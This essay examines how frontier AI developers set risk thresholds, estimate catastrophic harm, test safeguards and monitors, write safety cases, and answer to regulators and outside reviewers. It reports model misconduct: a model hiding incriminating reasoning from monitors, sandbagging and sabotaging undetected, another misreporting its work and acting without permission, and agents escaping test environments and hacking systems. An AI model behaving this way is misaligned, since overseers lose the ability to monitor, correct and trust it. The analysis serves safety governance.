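| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
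| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

For the same number of deaths, the Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones, so AI regulators have no standard figure to copy. They also have to decide whether a limit applies to each company or to all companies together. If ten AI companies each accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the combined yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000.

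Even so, the rise in GovAI's model, from 0.15% to 1.0%, is 85 times the yearly risk that the UK calls unacceptable for a transport accident with 1,000 deaths, and the epidemic would kill far more people. Safeguards that stopped 98% of the added risk would still leave the remainder above that limit. AI may offer much larger benefits than a chemical shipment. Koessler and colleagues note that greater benefits can justify a less strict limit, but somebody would have to make that argument openly.

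### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

In the hospital example, suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than $50 million of harm a year. The limit on total damage would then be $86 million, or 8.6 successful attacks. If 60 groups made 300 attempts in total, that limit would allow a success rate of up to 2.9% per attempt, compared with 1.8% without the model. The capability threshold would be the test score at which experts expect attackers to reach 2.9%.

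With 400 groups, the limit on the success rate would be 0.43%, which is lower than attackers' success rate without AI. No capability threshold could keep the harm within its limit, so the company would have to control who gets access. Uncertainty about the number of attackers therefore affects the capability threshold, even though the threshold is defined only by ability.

Setting the limit on harm first still has advantages. A company can use the same units for cyberattacks and weapons, so it is less likely to accept a much larger risk from one than from the other without noticing. It also can't wait for an estimate and then declare the result acceptable. But this gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. To guard against this, Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors or having different people estimate different steps.

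Developers' published policies may not state their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% on this criterion because its capability thresholds included no probabilities.

### Are the numbers worth having?

The most basic objection to estimating the probability of catastrophic harm is that there are few past cases to draw on. Even for ordinary cyberattacks the record is incomplete, because criminals don't report failed attempts. Experts can't easily fill the gap because they disagree so much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' estimates with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so an assessor who used the mean would report more than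 three times the risk of one who used the median.

The AI models agreed much more closely, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. They may have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement doesn't show that they are more accurate. The same caution applies to the simulated experts in SaferAI's models.

Errors can also be related, as in Anthropic's argument about misalignment. Suppose each of the three steps where AI helps in the hospital example has either a 30% or a 70% chance of success, with equal odds. The average chance of passing all three is 12.5% if these chances vary independently, but 18.5% if they are all high or all low together. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by drawing all the inputs for each simulation from the same expert, which preserves any tendency of that expert to be pessimistic about several steps. But SaferAI acknowledges that its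 models otherwise treat the inputs as independent.

A critic replying to SaferAI's post argued that this approach leaves out the most important effects, namely that attacks might multiply once they become profitable and that defenders might spend more as their losses grow. The critic would describe the AI model to experts and ask them directly how much damage they expect, so that they could take such reactions into account. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a broad question may lead each of them to imagine a different scenario, but it was not sure which method is more accurate.

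In the worm study, Halstead and Righetti used both direct questions and a model. Asking directly for the chance of a $10 billion attack gave answers roughly in line with history, but asking for total damage gave answers about ten times too high. This is some evidence that direct questions can't safely replace a model. Using both at least shows where they disagree.

#### False precision

A figure such as $151.5 million looks more certain than it is. The simplest remedy is to publish the range, because readers are unlikely to mistake "$8.8 million to $1.75 billion" for a measurement.

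A label such as "low" rests on the same kind of guesses as a numerical estimate, but outsiders can't see them. If a company publishes its numbers, a critic can argue, for example, that an estimate of 60 groups should be 400 and show how much that changes the result.

SaferAI compares AI risk assessment today with nuclear safety before 1975, when the US nuclear regulator published its first probabilistic study of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such events. The comparison has limits because attackers, unlike equipment faults, may adapt to a new safeguard.

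### How good are the forecasters?

The experts in these studies have underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance. The median expert in the worm study expected AI to let many hackers build powerful exploits by 2031, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think an unguarded copy of a model like Claude Mythos might already let them do so. In the epidemic study, most participants did not expect AI to beat human experts on the virology test until after 2030, although a model had already done so.

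These mistakes don't directly invalidate the estimates of harm, because the researchers asked what would happen if AI gained the ability, regardless of when. But people who misjudge what current models can do may also misjudge how much such models would help an attacker.

Experts also differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One participant's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the participant had ignored the baseline.

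Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to check than forecasts of frequent events. If the yearly risk of a major epidemic is 1.5%, there is an 86% chance of ten years without one. If the risk is 0.3%, the chance is 97%, so a decade without a major epidemic would barely help to show which estimate is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists calibration against real outcomes as a key unsolved problem. Researchers could make some progress by also asking the same experts to forecast things that can be checked within a year, such as total ransom payments, and giving more weight to the experts whose forecasts are accurate.

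## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Even with only a rough estimate of harm, a developer has to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back. It first tests its safeguards and works out how much risk they leave. It then compares this residual risk with an acceptance rule, and records who decided and why. Under OpenAI's governance framework, for example, if the residual risk is above an acceptable level, the company doesn't deploy the model until further measures have brought the risk down. The framework also calls for a safety margin, but it gives no figure for acceptable risk.

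The earlier hospital example shows how a numerical limit would work. Suppose the limit is $50 million of added harm a year. Safeguards that stop nine in ten criminal groups would meet it, because they cut the harm from $151.5 million to about $15 million. But if half the groups reach the model by a route where the safeguards aren't running, the safeguards stop only 45% of the groups and leave about $83 million of harm, which is over the limit.

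### When a safeguard isn't running

Anthropic had a gap like this for eleven months. It first deployed models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that until April 2026 those classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models or rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even an attacker with basic skills. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual reviews didn't cover the conversations.

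Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is probably right, although the search relied on one model to notice requests that people may have disguised.

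The February 2026 Risk Report didn't consider the feedback platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low, and it now thinks other unknown gaps are more likely. In February it had wrongly assumed that the filters ran everywhere, and better measurements of how well they worked would not have exposed that mistake.

A much simpler test could have done so. The developer lists every route by which anyone can reach a model, sends a forbidden request along each one, and checks that the filter blocks it and the log records it. Listing the routes is the hard part, because staff may not know about all of them. On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, that route gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without its biology filters. Anthropic learned of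 the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

### How well the running safeguards work

Once a developer knows that a safeguard is running, it can measure how often the safeguard fails. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. These figures compare two models, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved Astra during August. They also don't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of getting through after eight tries against Astra and after two against Sol.

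Besides the model's refusals, OpenAI uses classifiers and looks for abuse after the event. It also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Suppose the classifiers stop nine in ten of the harmful requests that the model accepts. Then 0.85% of all the harmful requests would get through. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the classifiers. If the classifiers stop only half of the requests that the model accepts, 4.25% get through, five times as many. A developer therefore needs to test its safeguards together, in the order an attacker meets them.

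Some safeguards also depend on people acting in time. In OpenAI's monitoring system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. An hour is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed to break into a browser, but an agent can send out a stolen password in seconds. OpenAI could use surprise drills to measure whether staff pause the work when they should. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

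### Astra's release

In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattack, so it paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet its stronger security controls. It restarted its large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, under the same framework that had led to the pause.

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. An attacker could misuse it, or the model could take unauthorized actions itself. To guard against misuse, OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It also trained Astra to respect security restrictions and extended its monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools, to guard against unauthorized actions. The company concluded that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

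However, one safeguard had become weaker. OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI responded that it had told the model to hide in these tests, and that Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol overall. This argument is reasonable for now, but OpenAI was relying more on the model's good behaviour while becoming less able to check it.

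OpenAI's evidence shows convincingly that Astra had better protection than Sol. It is weaker evidence that the protection was sufficient, because Astra was also much more capable and OpenAI hadn't published a standard for Critical safeguards in advance. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many attacks it expected or would accept, so an outsider who disagrees with the decision has no number to dispute.

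In its governance framework, OpenAI also promises to write down the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would stop being valid. For Astra, sensible conditions would include a jailbreak that works on almost any cyber request, or a further drop in what the monitors can detect. Writing these down before release makes it harder for a company to explain away bad news afterwards.

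### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the model failed honesty tests.

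*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization.

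The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch because of test results. It also shows how little the published levels covered. The High and Critical thresholds in the 2025 framework concern what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tends to behave. OpenAI hasn't published the bar that Jain mentioned, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model fell.

If the standard was only that a model behave no worse than the previous one, it is too low for a series of increasingly capable models. To keep the risk constant, the rate of harmful attempts has to fall as fast as their success rate rises.

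### Writing the argument down

A safety case is meant to make this kind of reasoning explicit. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that the argument has to be defensible and specific to a context. For example, a case for releasing a model to the public wouldn't justify giving contractors a version without filters.

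The author starts with a main claim and breaks it down until evidence can support each part. Take the claim that a model won't significantly help amateurs make a biological weapon. It could depend on these smaller claims:

- The filters stop nearly all requests for such help, including disguised ones.
- The filters run on every route to the model.
- A thief can't copy the weights and run the model without the filters.
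- Someone would notice quickly if any of this stopped being true.

Anthropic had plenty of evidence for the first claim in February 2026. An author who had to support the second claim would have needed to list the routes, and might have found the feedback platforms that way. A safety case can't guarantee that the list is complete, because its author may forget a route. Someone else should therefore check for missing routes.

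Google requires a safety case mainly before a release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents earlier, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doesn't yet claim to meet that standard.

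According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines call for a second person to look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the argument triggers a plan for pausing every run it affects. Auditors should also get enough access to check the evidence. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

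Automatic pauses are probably the most useful part, because staff saw some of the signs before the Hugging Face incident and let the tests continue. Under the new rule, the run stops unless someone acknowledges the alert, although that person could still wrongly dismiss it.

OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity. Training runs add a further difficulty because the model doesn't exist yet when the run starts. At that point the safety case can rest only on evidence from earlier models and the strength of the sandbox, and it has to be revised as results come in. The case is most trustworthy where it depends least on the model's good behaviour, for example where it shows that the sandbox has no connection to the internet.

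### Acceptance rules that depend on rivals

All the rules so far compare a model's risk with a fixed standard, even if a vague one. A developer can instead consider marginal risk, the harm its model adds to what other available models already make possible. The argument for this rule is that withholding a model prevents only harm that wouldn't happen without it, so if anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, withholding a well-guarded one protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of it.

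The reasoning works for one release but can fail for the whole industry. Suppose each release is allowed to raise the yearly risk of some attack by up to a tenth of its current level. Eight releases could then more than double the risk, although each one passed. The reasoning can also fail when two companies offer models that give the same dangerous help. Withdrawing either model alone changes nothing, so each company can put its marginal risk at zero, even though together they cause all of the added harm.

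The comparison also requires facts that a developer may not have about a rival's model. A rival's model with the same test scores could have better filters or be open only to approved customers. Anthropic therefore has good reason to require additional analysis when a Risk Report uses this argument, though the company does that analysis itself.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a related clause that lets it adjust its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Under this clause, OpenAI doesn't have to hold back alone when that would achieve little, and outsiders can at least see any change.

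But these conditions don't set a minimum level of protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 98% of attempts and a careless rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It would have to argue that the change added little risk overall, which is the marginal argument again. A third company could then point to OpenAI's 60% to justify lowering its own standard.

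Anthropic no longer promises to meet its industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it commits to staying in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which lets a careless rival lower the standard, this commitment raises the standard when rivals are careful. It avoids using one company's lapse to justify another's, but it requires confidence about several competitors at once, and any one of them can prevent the commitment from taking effect.

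Shared rules would remove much of this difficulty. In September, OpenAI said it would work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. It later proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, the safeguard that had weakened in Astra. The proposal leaves open where the first limit lies and what a developer must do to pass it, and competitors are most likely to disagree on these points.

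### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Under the Code, a developer defines measurable risk tiers for each kind of harm, based at least partly on a model's abilities, and explains how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The developer must allow a safety margin and may not simply go ahead if it finds the risk unacceptable.

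Under the Code, the tiers should also include at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 has no such tier for Astra on cyberattack, because its top tier repeats the Critical threshold, which Astra has met. OpenAI needs a higher tier or some other criterion to distinguish Astra from a far more dangerous successor.

A developer has to revisit its decision to accept a risk. For models covered by the EU's rules, OpenAI has committed to updating its report to regulators if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident or further training. It will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

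California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concentrate on disclosure, and neither sets a level of risk above which a developer must hold a model back. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor dropped the ban and is much closer to California's law.

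| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The developer, subject to challenge by the Commission | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
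| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a single violation in California.

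The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. It also reported that some lawyers thought the law did not cover such testing because of an exemption for research.

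That argument seems stronger for a model that nobody outside the company has used than for one that is also on sale. If the argument succeeds, the Commission could challenge a company's decision to release a model but not its decision to test the model without the usual safeguards, and the July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. OpenAI's governance framework similarly covers models the company has deployed externally, but covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight.

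### Who checks the decision

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. People in all three groups may see problems that outsiders miss, but they answer to a company that loses money when it delays a launch.

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did much of this work, at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, also gives OpenAI's reply that the team still exists, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement who all report to Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate kinds of risk. This could make it harder to notice a danger that combines several of these risks, such as a model whose hacking ability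 makes its misalignment more serious. But two months later Jain announced that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so the new arrangement hasn't stopped the company from rejecting a model.

Other reports suggest that schedules have affected the results. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two employees who warned executives months before OpenAI's models escaped. The executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued that the company rushed from one launch to the next without taking enough care. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps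 strengthening its safety and security practices. Its new vetoes would help only if senior staff felt free to use them close to a deadline.

#### Access for outsiders

Outside testers don't share the company's deadlines, but they depend on it for access. OpenAI's own experts tested Astra with web access. Irregular tested it without, and a verdict based only on Irregular's tests would have been too reassuring. METR had eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but readers of its public report can't see most of METR's strongest evidence.

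On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Within weeks OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, urged the company to keep that promise and not use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR. They say they believe they stayed within the mandates of their jobs when they worked with outsiders. The letter gives only their side, so it isn't enough to judge whether the dismissals were justified. They also worry about the effect on colleagues, which is plausible either way, because staff who don't know what they may share with an auditor will tend to share less.

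Developers also have a great deal of say in who reviews them. OpenAI's governance framework states that the company "may" seek outside experts, not that it always will. At Anthropic, whether outside review is compulsory depends partly on the company's own judgment of whether a model has passed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for a review when the August report came out.

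Anthropic also tried using Mythos 5 as an internal reviewer for that report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model wrote that the section it had reviewed was largely faithful, but that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also wrote that Anthropic could have published a redacted incident in a more abstract form. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A model is useful for finding omissions because it can read far more of the record than a person could in the same time. But this review wasn't independent, because the report was about the risks from Claude models, including Mythos 5 itself.

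Government testers have fewer reasons to please the developer, and AISI's hacking exercises revealed overstepping by Astra that OpenAI's own honeypot tests did not. OpenAI promised in August to let relevant government agencies test the model. But a government body that tests by invitation can't require a particular version or more time before a release. The Commission can now demand more than an invited tester can for models on the European market. A fixed minimum period for outside testing, starting when the developer hands over a nearly final version, would also stop a launch date from shortening the review.

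#### Doubts among the staff

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report doesn't show how many employees hold each view, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. Still, these employees have seen models and test results that outsiders haven't, so their doubts are a good reason to look for weaknesses in a company's published argument.

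Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but the model still works on the company's own code, servers and research, and fewer outsiders can examine it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A developer that shelves a release still needs to decide just as carefully which of its own staff and systems may use the model.
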